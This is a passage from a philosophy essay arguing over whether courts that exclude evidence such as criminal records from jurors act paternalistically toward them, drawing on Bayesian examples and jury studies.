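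That suggests a better version of Pritchard's reply. A university keeps information from students during an exam so that the examiner can learn something, whereas a court keeps evidence from jurors to improve the jurors' own beliefs. Perhaps that is enough to make excluding evidence *epistemic* paternalism, regardless of who gets the other benefits.

### Jackson's dilemma

Whether it is enough depends on what it means to interfere for someone's epistemic good. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, understands this in terms of motivating reasons (the considerations the interferer acts on), not considerations that would justify the act. She then asks whether the person's epistemic good must be the interferer's only motive, and finds problems with both answers.

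If epistemic paternalism must be solely for the epistemic good of the person interfered with, it is very rare, and most of the famous examples don't qualify. Jackson discusses several of Goldman's. Health teachers don't give drug dealers equal time because they don't want their pupils to take drugs. Governments restrict false advertising largely because of what people might buy. A judge cares what jurors believe because she wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. A philosophy teacher who steers her students' inquiry purely so that they will understand an abstract debate would still qualify, but a theory that applies mainly to such cases is less interesting than Goldman's examples suggested.

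If epistemic paternalism can also have non-epistemic motives, Jackson can't see what makes it distinctively epistemic. It interferes with inquiry, but perhaps mostly for practical or moral reasons, and then it is unclear why it needs its own theory. One could require the epistemic motive to be the weightiest, or strong enough to have moved the interferer by itself. Jackson thinks philosophers have barely explored these options. When she discusses whether epistemic paternalism can be justified, she assumes that an act counts only if its primary motive is epistemic. Since she also doubts that a judge's primary motive is epistemic, the jury case doesn't count under that assumption either.

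Allowing other motives is a bigger problem for the jury case than for Goldman's other examples. Health teachers who had no interest in their pupils' beliefs as such would still be trying to keep the pupils healthy, which is ordinary paternalism. But if a judge had no such interest in the jurors' beliefs, the remaining aim would be to protect the defendant, which is not paternalism toward the jurors at all. Bullock argues that epistemic paternalism is not distinct from general paternalism if true beliefs matter only because they make people's lives go better. Someone who accepts that result could still use the health class as an example of paternalism, but not the jury.

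Jackson tests the judge's motives with an unusual case in which false beliefs, rather than true ones, would lead jurors to convict the guilty and free the innocent. The judge would then probably lose interest in correcting the jurors' beliefs. She might still refuse to lie to them, since there are other reasons not to lie, but she might well withhold evidence that would inform them better.

Something close to this could happen in an ordinary trial. Suppose the man did burgle the post office, and did it to pay for his daughter's operation. If the jurors hear about the operation, they will acquit him out of pity. If they don't, they will assume he was greedy and convict him. A judge who keeps it from them leaves them with a false belief about his motive but gets the right verdict. She would have a reason to do so under Rule 403, which guards against verdicts based on emotion.

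In that trial the jurors still believe, correctly, that he did it. It is hard to invent a case in which a false belief about guilt itself leads to the right verdict, because jurors are supposed to vote as they believe. For the same reason, a ruling that promotes accurate verdicts usually promotes accurate beliefs too, so it is hard to tell from ordinary rulings whether a judge values both or only the verdicts. Jackson seems right that most judges would choose the accurate verdict if they couldn't have both.

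Jackson's test shows that judges value the jurors' beliefs mainly as a means, but not whose good those beliefs serve. Bullock discusses the charge that US officials misled the public about drugs, for instance by suggesting that crack cocaine is instantly addictive. Any officials who did this to keep people from ruining their own lives were paternalistic, even though they spread false beliefs. They would fail Jackson's test as clearly as the judge does, but they used people's beliefs for those people's own good, while the judge uses the jurors' beliefs for the good of the defendant and the public.

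### Better beliefs as a means

A defender of the courtroom example could accept all this and point out that the judge still intends to improve the jurors' beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij's condition mentions the purpose of making people epistemically better off, but doesn't require this to be the final purpose. So the question is whether you act for someone's good when you improve her beliefs as a means to another person's good.

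Suppose a bus company makes its drivers take a yearly eye test and gives glasses to those who fail. The drivers then see better, even on their days off, and some of them would never have gone to an optician. The company intends them to see better, but it pays for the tests to protect passengers and people crossing the road, and it would stop paying if a bus crash couldn't hurt anybody. Few people would call this paternalism toward the drivers, even though they benefit.

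Simpson's *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* (2022) describes a case with the same structure, with beliefs in place of eyesight. A lecturer suspects that a student paid somebody to write his essay, and asks a colleague what she makes of the evidence. He doesn't mention that the student became defensive when asked about it, because he thinks this is easy to misread and that her opinion will be more reliable without it. Simpson presents this alongside the jury trial as a case in which epistemic paternalism is plainly justifiable, and the lecturer's reason for keeping quiet does seem sound. His colleague may end up with a more accurate view of the student, and may even be glad of it, but he is using her rather like an instrument, to get a reliable opinion for himself.

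The opposite conclusion has some support, because we often ignore people's ultimate motives when we say whom they are helping. A dentist who fills teeth only for the money still treats her patients for their benefit. If so, perhaps a judge who improves jurors' beliefs only for the defendant's sake is still doing it for the jurors' benefit.

The dentist's patient, though, came to her with a toothache. The dentist agreed to treat it, and relieving it remains the purpose of the treatment whatever she plans to do with her fee. Most jurors come to court because they were summoned, not because they want help finding out who burgled the post office. They and the judge are there to try the defendant, and their beliefs matter to the court because it needs a verdict.

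Dworkin makes a similar distinction when he discusses motorcycle helmets. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcyclists to wear them, partly on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin found this reasoning dubious, but he saw that it was quite different in kind from concern for the rider. A legislature that cared only about public spending would be protecting taxpayers, even if it could do so only by protecting riders.

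The improvement condition therefore has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the interferer need only intend the other person to be epistemically better off, for whatever further purpose. Excluding evidence that would mislead jurors meets that condition, but so does what the lecturer did to his colleague. On the strong reading, the interferer must act at least partly because being better informed is good for that person. Exclusion doesn't meet that condition unless judges or rulemakers have some concern for the jurors not yet mentioned. Goldman's description of the courtroom is defensible on the weak reading, but epistemic paternalism in that sense is not a kind of paternalism as premise 1 defines it. Anyone who still wants to count it as one needs an account in which paternalism doesn't have to aim at the person's good.

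### After the verdict

Nobody can inspect a judge's motives directly, so it helps to look at when courts stop withholding the evidence. If courts keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors for the jurors' own sake, they should have some reason to keep withholding it for as long as it would mislead those jurors. If they withhold it for the defendant's sake, that reason ends once those jurors can no longer convict him.

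Suppose the jury acquits the man and the judge discharges the jurors. One of them goes home, looks up his name online and finds the two burglary convictions. She is no better at weighing them than she was that morning, and she may well conclude, with too much confidence, that she has just let a burglar go free. The order not to look him up ended with the trial, and nobody tries to stop her.

Her interest in the truth did not end with the trial. Simpson, following Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, holds that a true belief benefits someone epistemically only if it is about something that interests her. After a week of listening to witnesses, this juror is probably more interested in who burgled the post office than almost anyone outside the man's family. If her epistemic good were the reason for shielding her, that reason would be at least as strong on the evening after the verdict as during the trial.

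When judges explain the ban on research to jurors, they also appeal to the jurors' concern for the courts. In an instruction reprinted in a National Law Review article, the judge tells jurors that "for our system of justice to work as it should", they must resist the temptation to do research. The article's complaint that this doesn't explain why the system requires it is fair, but the judge doesn't suggest that jurors would be better off not knowing.

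Newspaper readers provide a similar test. In the United States, a local newspaper covering the trial is generally free to print the man's record. Its readers come from much the same population as the jurors and are presumably just as likely to overrate the record. Judges tell jurors not to read the coverage, but they leave everyone else free to read it and form an opinion. Unlike the jurors, these readers have no vote. That difference fits the account in *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), an article in the Virginia Law Review, which describes the exclusions as blindfolding jurors to facts that might influence their decisions in legally unacceptable ways.

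These tests are evidence of purpose but don't prove it. A swimming teacher may care whether children drown at the beach, yet make them wear armbands only in her lessons because her authority is limited to those lessons. A court's authority over a juror is likewise limited to the trial. Protecting newspaper readers would also mean censoring the press, which would do far too much harm to be justified by slightly more accurate opinions about a burglary. A court could therefore want everyone to have accurate beliefs but act on this only with jurors.

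Still, a swimming teacher who cared would at least tell the parents that their child couldn't swim yet. A judge could likewise easily warn jurors, as she discharged them, that a criminal record usually proves less than people think, but this is not a standard part of discharging a jury. A discharged juror has the same biases and curiosity she had that morning. The only relevant change is that she can no longer send the defendant to prison, which is a good reason to think that withholding the evidence was meant to protect him.

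Jurors have little to lose from being wrong, which makes it harder to believe that courts withhold evidence to protect them. *From the Cutting Room Floor*, a blog post on the rationality of juries, argues that a juror has little incentive to think carefully because an ill-founded opinion won't make her any poorer. The post treats hiding some evidence as a second-best remedy. This unflattering view of jurors would give courts a reason to control them, but even on this view, jurors' mistakes harm other people rather than the jurors themselves.

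### Protecting the jurors themselves

Jurors can lose things other than money, and judges can act to protect them. Suppose the prosecutor in a murder trial has forty photographs of the body, and the judge allows three. She might worry that the rest would make the jurors so angry that they would convict whoever was in front of them, or that the jurors would have nightmares. If she acts to prevent the nightmares, and doesn't ask the jurors whether they would like to see the photographs anyway, she is being paternalistic toward them even on a strict definition. It isn't epistemic paternalism, because she is protecting their peace of mind, and they may know slightly less about the wounds as a result.

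The two tests give a different result here. A judge who wants to spare people distress has the same reason to spare the court clerk and the families in the public gallery, none of whom has a vote. She also has no reason to want the jurors to see the other thirty-seven photographs after the trial. A judge worried about anger needs to think only about the jurors, and only until they reach a verdict. Since the tests can reveal a concern for the jurors when a judge has one, their negative result for the exclusion of the convictions is better evidence that no such concern lies behind it.

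The legal historian James Q. Whitman argues in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that the rule that jurors should acquit if they have a reasonable doubt began as a protection for jurors. He traces it to Christian teaching about the dangers of judging other people. A juror who helped to hang an innocent man risked damnation, so if he was in doubt, it was safer for his soul not to condemn. On Whitman's account, the rule was originally meant to reassure frightened jurors that they could convict without endangering their souls, as long as any remaining doubts were not reasonable. Lawyers now explain the rule as a protection for defendants, but he argues that this purpose came later.

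Not every historian would accept Whitman's account, but if he is right, a central rule of the criminal trial existed for the jurors' own good. The rule was hardly paternalistic, since the jurors wanted the reassurance and it kept no evidence from them. But his history suggests a way to argue that excluding evidence is for their good too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral paternalism, interference to protect a person's moral welfare, and mentions Plato's belief that people who act wrongly damage their own souls. Perhaps a judge who excludes misleading evidence is saving the jurors from doing something as terrible as convicting an innocent man.

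However, if a juror overrates the convictions in good faith, the man suffers for her mistake, but it is hard to see how her character is any worse than if she had never heard about them. The argument works better for a juror who would convict without proof because she thinks burglars belong in prison. Keeping the record from her saves her from acting unjustly, but it corrects none of her beliefs about the post office, so it would be moral rather than epistemic paternalism.

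The argument also applies to far too many laws. If saving people from wrongdoing is enough to make a law paternalistic, then a law against murder is paternalistic toward would-be murderers, and a law against drink-driving is paternalistic toward drivers who might have killed someone. Plato might have accepted that, but most people would say that these laws exist to protect victims and that any benefit to the characters of would-be killers is incidental.

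Excluding evidence might spare a juror some later regret, a more ordinary harm than damnation, by making her less likely to convict an innocent man. But it can also cause regret. The juror who acquitted the burglary defendant and then found his record may wonder whether she freed a guilty man, and she might have been less troubled if she had heard about the record in court and weighed it with everything else. A judge trying to protect jurors from regret would have to consider both risks. When the Advisory Committee and the Supreme Court gave reasons for keeping out evidence of bad character, they wrote about what jurors might do to defendants, not how jurors would feel afterwards.

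## Whether jurors are better informed when they are told less

Keeping evidence from jurors for the sake of their beliefs makes sense only if they are likely to form more accurate beliefs without it. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij think they are. If that is right, anyone who calls exclusion partly paternalistic can at least point to a benefit to the jurors, whatever the judge's other aims. Otherwise, a judge who excludes evidence to improve the jurors' beliefs is making a mistake.

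### How much exaggeration it takes

Suppose a juror at the burglary trial has heard about the witness and the crowbar but not about the convictions. Her credence that the man is guilty, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.70. How far the convictions ought to move her depends on their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is that he would have such a record if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Say that it is 1.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

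A credence of 0.70 in guilt means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. If the juror heard about the record and weighed it correctly, she would multiply those odds by the record's ratio of 1.5 and get 3.5 to 1, a credence of 0.78. But if she thinks that burglars never change, she might treat the record as though its ratio were 6, which would give her odds of 14 to 1 and a credence of 0.93. Her credence is 0.08 too low without the record and 0.16 too high with it, so exclusion leaves her closer to the right figure.

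She has to exaggerate a good deal for that to be true, though:

| Ratio the juror gives the record | Her credence in guilt | Her error |
|---|---|---|
| Never hears about it | 0.70 | 0.08 too low |
| 1.5 (correct) | 0.78 | None |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.05 too high |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 too high |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.13 too high |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.16 too high |

Excluding the record leaves a juror closer to the right credence only if she would otherwise give it a ratio above about 2.5. A juror who treats it as 2 is exaggerating its strength, but she is still closer than if the judge had kept it from her. Stronger evidence makes exclusion harder to defend on this measure. If the record deserved a ratio of 6, the right credence would be 0.93, and even a juror who became certain of the man's guilt would be closer to it than one who stayed at 0.70.

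Excluding the record can also make the juror's beliefs more accurate without changing her vote. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but suppose she would convict at 0.90 or above. If she gave the record a likelihood ratio of 3, she would reach 0.88 and still acquit. Her credence would be further from 0.78 than if she had never heard about the record, so exclusion would help her. It would not help the defendant unless her opinion swayed other jurors. A judge who wanted her beliefs to be accurate for her own sake would care about this case almost as much as the one where she reaches 0.93. In Michelson, the Supreme Court worried mainly about jurors who would convict.

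### What jurors do with a criminal record

Whether real jurors are more like the one who uses 6 or the one who uses 2 is an empirical question. Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, approached people in laundromats, supermarkets, airports and private homes around Boston, and 160 of them agreed to read a two-page summary of a trial and give a verdict. Half read about a car theft and half about a murder. The summaries differed in what they revealed about the defendant's past, which produced eight groups of 20 people. These are the percentages who voted to convict:

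| Defendant's record | Car theft trial | Murder trial | Both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 35% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Same crime | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Different crime | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The different crime was murder in the car theft trial and car theft in the murder trial. Everyone who learned of a record also read an instruction to use it only in deciding whether to believe the defendant's testimony. But their ratings of his credibility didn't vary reliably with his record, and they rated him far below the other witnesses whatever they knew about his past. So the record seems to have affected verdicts in some other way. It didn't always count against him, either, since a car theft record lowered the conviction rate in the murder trial, although with groups of 20 the difference was only three votes.

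None of this shows that jurors gave the record too much weight. Wissler and Saks deliberately wrote cases in which the defendant's guilt was unclear, and Laudan and Allen (2011), in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths*, point out that almost any further evidence of guilt can tip a close case. Suppose every juror would put the probability of guilt at 0.87 without the record and would convict at 0.90. If they all gave the record the correct likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would reach 0.91. The conviction rate would rise from 0 to 100 per cent, even though every juror had reasoned correctly.

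A higher conviction rate doesn't show that the jurors' beliefs changed. Wissler and Saks cite the legal scholar Richard Lempert's suggestion that jurors would regret wrongly convicting a man with a record less than wrongly convicting anyone else, and so would demand less proof. After learning of a defendant's record, a juror might correctly raise her credence in his guilt from 0.70 to 0.78, and convict because she had also lowered her standard of proof to 0.75. Excluding the record would protect the defendant from that lower standard, but leave her slightly less informed about his guilt.

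Lempert also had reasons to expect jurors to give a criminal record too much weight. Jurors don't know how often people with a record commit further crimes, and they may guess too high. They may also count the record twice, because it often helps to explain why the police arrested the defendant and why jurors already suspect him. If the police only looked for burglars among people with burglary convictions, every defendant would have one, guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the conviction would prove nothing.

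Laudan and Allen put more trust in data from real trials. Their main source is a study of 358 felony trials in four American cities in 2000 and 2001. The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans analysed these trials in 2009, concentrating on defendants with criminal records. Whether the jury knew about the record seemed to make hardly any difference. Among defendants with records who didn't testify, juries convicted 72.7 per cent when they knew about the record and 71.4 per cent when they didn't. Among those who did testify, the figures were 77.8 and 76.6 per cent. Yet juries acquitted defendants without a record nearly twice as often as defendants with one.

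Laudan and Allen think the most likely explanation is that jurors guess whether a defendant has a criminal record. A defendant with a clean record can say so, call character witnesses and testify without fear of what the prosecutor will bring up, so jurors may suspect that a defendant who does none of this has a record. That guess would sometimes be wrong, because some defendants with no record stay silent. In these trials, the conviction rate for such defendants was 71 per cent higher than for defendants with no record who testified.

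If that is right, the starting figure of 0.70 is unrealistic. A juror who hears nothing about the man's past has probably wondered about it, and she may imagine something worse than two burglaries. She might then give her guess too much weight, as she might have done with the burglaries if they had been admitted.

There are other explanations. *The Silence Penalty*, a more recent article that combines results from real trials with an experiment on 400 mock jurors, argues that jurors infer guilt from silence itself and that this harms defendants about as much as a criminal record does. That could explain why juries convict silent defendants with clean records, even if jurors don't guess about their past. Laudan and Allen also acknowledge that police and prosecutors may build stronger cases against people with records. Judges didn't choose at random which records to admit, so the trials where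 juries heard about them may have differed in other ways. There were only about 70 such trials, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

According to Colb (2009), in *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials*, Eisenberg and Hans found that juries were noticeably more willing to convict in close cases when they heard about the defendant's criminal record, although the record didn't affect the defendant's credibility. Since most trials are not close, an effect confined to close cases could easily disappear in an average over all trials. Eisenberg and Hans also suggested that juries require less proof to convict people with records. Colb is surprised that juries don't seem to treat the record as evidence of guilt at all, and worries that they may be locking up people they consider dangerous.

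These studies measure how often jurors convict, not how often they are right. The mock trials had no correct verdict, and in the real ones nobody could independently tell who was guilty. To find out whether jurors exaggerate the importance of a defendant's record, a researcher would have to know both how much weight they give it and how much they should.

The closest thing to a measurement of how heavily jurors weigh a criminal record is an experiment by Sally Lloyd-Bostock, which Laudan and Allen discuss. When mock jurors heard about a recent conviction for a similar crime, one average rose from about 51 to 66 per cent. Laudan and Allen call this average a conviction rate in one place and the probability that jurors gave to guilt in another. The second is more plausible, because they also report conviction rates of 22.2 per cent without the information and 22.9 per cent with it. If the averages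 are probabilities, and we treat them as one juror's credences, the record had the effect of a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A juror who used that ratio in the burglary example would be better off hearing about the record. But this is a single experiment, and jurors who heard nothing may already have suspected a record, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

### Being right by luck

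Even a juror who exaggerates the importance of the record may end up closer to the truth, because the man either burgled the post office or he didn't. If 0.78 is the right probability of guilt, then about 78 of every 100 defendants who face evidence like this are guilty. In those 78 trials, a juror who exaggerates the record and reaches 0.93 is closer to the truth than one who stays at 0.70, even though 0.70 is closer to 0.78. In the other 22 trials, the juror at 0.93 is much further from the truth.

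This is awkward for veritism, which counts only true and false belief as basic. A veritist can average over all 100 trials and penalise large errors more heavily, for example by squaring each juror's error before averaging. The result is 0.18 when jurors don't hear about the record and 0.20 when they hear about it and exaggerate, so exclusion does slightly better. But each juror sits on only one trial, and Ahlstrom-Vij thinks epistemic paternalism is justified only if very probably everyone subject to it benefits. Here most of the jurors would have been closer to the truth if the judge had let them hear about the record and exaggerate.

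The obvious response is that a juror who convicts a guilty man because she gave too much weight to his criminal record is right only by luck, so she doesn't know that he did it. Even if excluding the record doesn't bring her closer to the truth, perhaps it gives her good grounds for her belief, and so a better chance of knowledge.

Enoch, Fisher and Spectre, in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, argue that the law shouldn't value knowledge for its own sake. They ask you to imagine designing the legal system that your children will live under. You can choose a slightly more accurate system, or one with a few more wrongful convictions in which courts more often know what they declare. They think you obviously shouldn't accept even one extra wrongful conviction for the sake of that knowledge. They say the same about wrongful acquittals. A system of punishment causes so much suffering,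 they argue, that only something very important, such as preventing murders and rapes, can justify it, and each wrongful acquittal sacrifices some of that benefit.

The argument also applies to justification, certainty or any other epistemic status a finding might have. Enoch and colleagues accept that truth matters to the law, and that the law may give up some accuracy for other things, such as giving the police reason to search people legally. But they call it fetishism to give up accuracy just so that a court can have knowledge. If aiming at knowledge makes verdicts more accurate, a court should aim at it, but only for the sake of accuracy. They compare this to a professor who tells jokes because students learn more when they are awake. Her reason to be entertaining comes entirely from her reasons to teach well.

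If they are right, a court shouldn't exclude evidence to give jurors better-grounded beliefs when this would make verdicts less accurate. When exclusion makes verdicts more accurate, that is reason enough to exclude. Either way, the effect on jurors' knowledge doesn't help justify the ruling.

A defender of the jurors' interests can reply that something may have value even if we would never accept wrongful convictions to get it. Enoch and colleagues concede this. Knowledge might still matter when two rules are equally accurate, or when a court could obtain it through some other sacrifice, such as spending more on juror training. Pritchard also argues that even if only true belief has basic epistemic value, knowledge may have practical or ethical value that a lucky true belief lacks, which would give a paternalist some reason to promote it. For instance, a juror with good grounds for her verdict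 can explain it to herself years later, and a new newspaper story is less likely to make her doubt it.

The reply shows that a judge could want jurors to have knowledge without being a fetishist. But if she treats their knowledge only as a tie-breaker, it will almost never affect which evidence she admits. Someone who says that exclusion is partly for the jurors' sake presumably means that the jurors' good makes some difference to what judges exclude.

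Enoch and colleagues make a further concession that looks more promising for the jurors, which is that conscientious fact-finders perhaps should look for certainty, even though the people who design the system should not. They cite Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, who said that as a judge he looks for certainty and would acquit someone if he were convinced only that guilt was 90 per cent likely. Similarly, a baseball umpire should just call the balls and strikes, even if the people who write the rules think about television ratings. But deciding what evidence to admit is part of designing the system. A juror may be right to care whether she knows, but on their view this can't explain why the judge excluded the convictions.

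### What the juror still doesn't know

The juror who stays at 0.70 doesn't know that the man has two burglary convictions, a relevant fact that she would probably like to know. If she learned of them and gave them too much weight, she would gain one true belief but have a less accurate opinion on another question. Whether she would be better off overall depends on how much each matters, which we can't determine by counting beliefs.

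The court decides in advance which question matters, and Simpson thinks this is why withholding evidence works better in trials than elsewhere. In ordinary life, people's interests change as they learn. Someone who starts with a book about the Vietnam War may end up absorbed in war photography, and a person who hides misleading books from her can't know what else she would have got out of them. At a trial, the question of guilt stays fixed. But the court chose that question, and a juror may have become more curious about why the police searched the defendant's van.

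The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that withholding evidence can damage beliefs on questions that the person withholding it never considered. He calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with pollution from a factory. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to believe it too. Peacock knows that Green and Scarlett had a bitter divorce, and Mustard expects her to make too much of it, so he doesn't tell her that someone saw Scarlett leaving the mansion on the evening of the murder. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

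But Green had also discovered that Wadsworth was committing insurance fraud. Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, but Mustard doesn't. If Peacock had heard that Scarlett was at the mansion, she would have worked out that Scarlett was in on the fraud. By not telling her, Mustard improved her belief about the murder but kept her from learning something else important, that Scarlett was involved in the fraud.

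To avoid this, Mustard would have needed to be a good detective and to know a lot about what Peacock already knew. Joshi thinks people who withhold evidence rarely know this much about their audience. He also expects most spillovers to be harmful, because people are generally good at judging what evidence shows, even if they go wrong on the particular question that worries the person withholding it.

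Something similar could happen at the burglary trial. Suppose the police searched the man's van two hours after the break-in because they were checking on known burglars nearby. Jurors who don't know about his record will find this puzzling. One may decide that the police had a secret tip-off, and another that they were harassing a stranger. Both are wrong, and their mistakes may affect how they judge the burglary charge. The juror who believes in the tip-off may become more confident that the man is guilty than she would have been if she had known about his convictions.

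Joshi himself doesn't think spillovers are a serious objection to excluding evidence in court. He says it matters little if jurors get a false idea of the defendant's character, compared with deciding correctly whether he is guilty, and they can find out more after the trial. These are good reasons to accept exclusion, but they don't show that it is good for the jurors. The question of guilt outweighs everything else a juror might want to know mainly because of what a wrong answer would do to the defendant and the public. Someone concerned with a juror's beliefs as a whole would have to take the spillovers more seriously.

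### Whether a verdict needs belief

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that a jury should report what it accepts, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a verdict expresses what jurors believe. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and you can't decide to feel this. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when you decide what to do or think in some context. A defence lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is telling the truth, even if she privately doubts it.

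Suppose a juror overhears two court clerks discussing the defendant's previous convictions, and her credence that he is guilty rises to 0.93. She can't simply choose to stop believing it. But she might still ask what the evidence given in court proves, conclude that it isn't enough and vote to acquit. A judge sitting alone also has to decide only on the admitted evidence whenever she excludes something she has already read. If these verdicts are proper, a court needs jurors to accept the right things for the purposes of the trial. It has to worry about their beliefs only because people find it hard to keep belief and acceptance separate.

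Exclusion would then be a practical convenience, since it is easier to keep the convictions from a juror than to have her reason around them. This makes it harder to say that the judge is trying to improve the juror's beliefs. Accepting the right things might still leave her epistemically better off, but she accepts them as part of a job that ends with the verdict. Helping her do that job well might be considerate, but it is mostly for the sake of the verdict.

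Cohen's view is less convincing for convictions than for acquittals. We can understand a juror who says "I think he did it, but they haven't proved it", but we would be alarmed by one who said "I think he's innocent, but I accept that he's guilty". Enoch and colleagues also observe that it sounds strange to say we don't know he did it but should convict him anyway. So a court probably wants jurors to believe a defendant is guilty before they convict him. That gives it a reason to care what they believe, but the reason is again to protect the defendant, because a juror's honest doubt makes it harder to imprison an innocent man.

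### The jury as a group

Excluding evidence may benefit the jury even if it does not benefit the individual jurors. The jury reaches the verdict, and a group can hold a position that differs from what its members privately think. A hiring committee, for example, may settle on a candidate who was nobody's favourite. If we treat the jury as a fact-finder in its own right, exclusion might improve its view of the burglary without leaving each juror better informed overall.

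If the judge is protecting the jury as a group, that would explain why courts stop being concerned with jurors' beliefs after the verdict. A discharged juror who looks up the man's record at home is no longer part of a jury. This view also fits one way that excluding evidence could make verdicts more accurate, which is by preventing mistakes that all the jurors share. Discussion can correct some mistakes when jurors make different ones, but if all twelve give the record too much weight, they are more likely to reassure one another.

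Experiments give conflicting results on whether discussion helps. Laudan and Allen report that Hans and Doob, who used mock juries of four people, found a conviction rate of 40 per cent when the juries were told of the defendant's criminal record and zero when they were not. Caretta and Moreland found no difference after the jurors had deliberated. Wissler and Saks did not test the effect of discussion, because their subjects never discussed the case with anyone.

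It is also unclear how a jury could be better off, which is the harder problem. Knowing things can be useful or satisfying in a juror's life, but a jury has only a task to perform. Excluding evidence may help it perform that task better, and we could call this an epistemic improvement. But a new battery helps a clock keep time without benefiting the clock; it benefits the people who need to know the time. Enoch and colleagues mention the philosopher Lewis Ross's argument that what applies to individuals need not apply to courts or juries. Ross was discussing knowledge and statistical evidence, but the same caution seems right for well-being.

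The individual jurors go without the information, not the jury as a body. The judge forbids each juror to look up the defendant on her phone, and each goes home wondering whether he has done this before. If the jury benefits while the jurors bear the restriction, the judge is not restricting people for their own good. Similarly, a football club that bans its players from drinking the night before a match may be doing what is best for the team, but that doesn't make the ban paternalistic toward any individual player.

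## Whether distrust of jurors is enough to make exclusion paternalistic

A juror who later learned that the court had hidden evidence from her might feel insulted and say that it had treated her like a child. Telling her that the court did it for the defendant probably wouldn't help. The strongest reply to the beneficiary objection starts from her complaint. On this view, you act paternalistically when you distrust someone's judgement and substitute your own, whoever benefits. If so, Premise 1 is false, and it doesn't matter that judges exclude criminal records for the defendant's sake.

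### Shiffrin's account

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin defended an account of this kind in 2000, in an essay about courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes her definition in full. A's behaviour toward B, which can include failing to do something, is paternalistic if it meets four conditions:

- A aims to affect B or B's "sphere of legitimate agency", or to avoid affecting them.
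- A's judgement or agency takes the place of B's.
- The behaviour is directed at "B's own interests or matters that legitimately lie within B's control".
- A does it because she thinks her own judgement or agency in those matters is, or probably is, better than B's in some respect.

The "or" in the third condition helps a defender of the courtroom example. Interfering with B's own interests counts, and so does interfering with anything else that is properly B's to decide, even if A is thinking of somebody else's good. Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, describes two of Shiffrin's cases. In one, a park ranger stops someone from attempting a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be heartbroken if it went wrong. In the other, someone at a conference interrupts a questioner and makes the point himself because he thinks he can put it more eloquently. Neither is trying to benefit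 the person they interfere with, but Shiffrin thinks they still deliver the insult typical of paternalism, because they take charge of something that was the other person's to do.

The judge at the burglary trial looks rather like the ranger, with the jurors in the climber's place and the defendant in the spouse's. She easily meets Shiffrin's first condition, because she means to affect what the jurors believe, or at least how they vote.

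The second condition mostly fits too. If the jurors had heard about the two convictions, they would have decided how much the convictions proved. The ruling makes that decision for them by giving the convictions no weight, though they still decide the question of guilt. But Rule 404(b) gave the judge no choice, so the rulemakers' judgement replaces hers as well as the jurors'. If this is paternalism, some of it is paternalism toward the judge.

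Whether the fourth condition applies depends on the reason for the rule. It doesn't apply to the rule about repairs, which has nothing to do with how well jurors think. It does apply to Rule 404(b), at least if the rulemakers thought that jurors would misuse a criminal record. Here Shiffrin's account covers more than Ahlstrom-Vij's improvement condition, because she mentions agency as well as judgement. In Begon's example, you hide the cigarettes of someone who agrees that she ought to stop smoking. You trust her opinion about smoking but not her willpower. Similarly, the court distrusts what a juror would do, rather than what she would believe, if she would convict without proof because she thinks burglars belong in prison.

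### Quong's narrower account

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong also thinks paternalism involves a low opinion of someone's abilities, but he keeps the requirement that it aim at that person's good. On his 2011 definition, which Begon quotes, A acts paternalistically when A tries to improve B's welfare, interests, values or the like in a situation B faces, and does so because A doubts that B, even with the relevant information, would handle the situation in a way that advances them. The doubt can be about B's reasoning, willpower or control over her emotions.

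Exclusion fails both parts. The judge isn't trying to make the jurors' lives go better, and she has no opinion about whether they can look after themselves. A juror who is hopeless at assessing criminal records could still be excellent at managing her money, her health and her marriage.

Quong adds that acting on someone's ignorance expresses no negative judgement about her if the ignorance isn't her fault. One of Lempert's reasons for expecting jurors to overrate a criminal record was that they don't know how often convicted people reoffend. If that is the only problem, nobody has to think badly of the jurors' reasoning. But the natural remedy would be to tell them the reoffending rate, and a rulemaker who hides the record instead presumably doubts that the figure would help.

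So only Shiffrin's version of the distrust account can classify the courtroom example as paternalism. Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about the ranger and the interrupter, but that is a weak argument against her account. A better test is to ask what the jurors legitimately control.

### Whose decision it was

Jurors decide the verdict, but Rule 104 gives the judge the decision about whether evidence is admissible. So a judge who excludes evidence seems to be doing her own job rather than taking over anyone else's.

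Many orchestras audition players behind a screen because they doubt that the panel would ignore a player's sex or reputation. The panel still chooses the player, and the screen doesn't take a decision away from the panel, which never had the choice of whether to look. Excluding evidence could likewise reflect distrust of jurors without taking a decision away from them.

But you can treat someone paternalistically by withholding something that is entirely yours. In Groll's example, Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. Her only way to get to tonight's concert is her friend Rob's car, and he knows she will take it with or without permission, so he hides his keys to protect her hearing. The keys are his, but many people would call this obviously paternalistic. Quong uses a similar example against Shiffrin, in which he refuses to lend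 someone £50 because he fears they will spend it on heroin. He argues that Shiffrin should count the refusal as paternalistic but can't, because the £50 is under his control.

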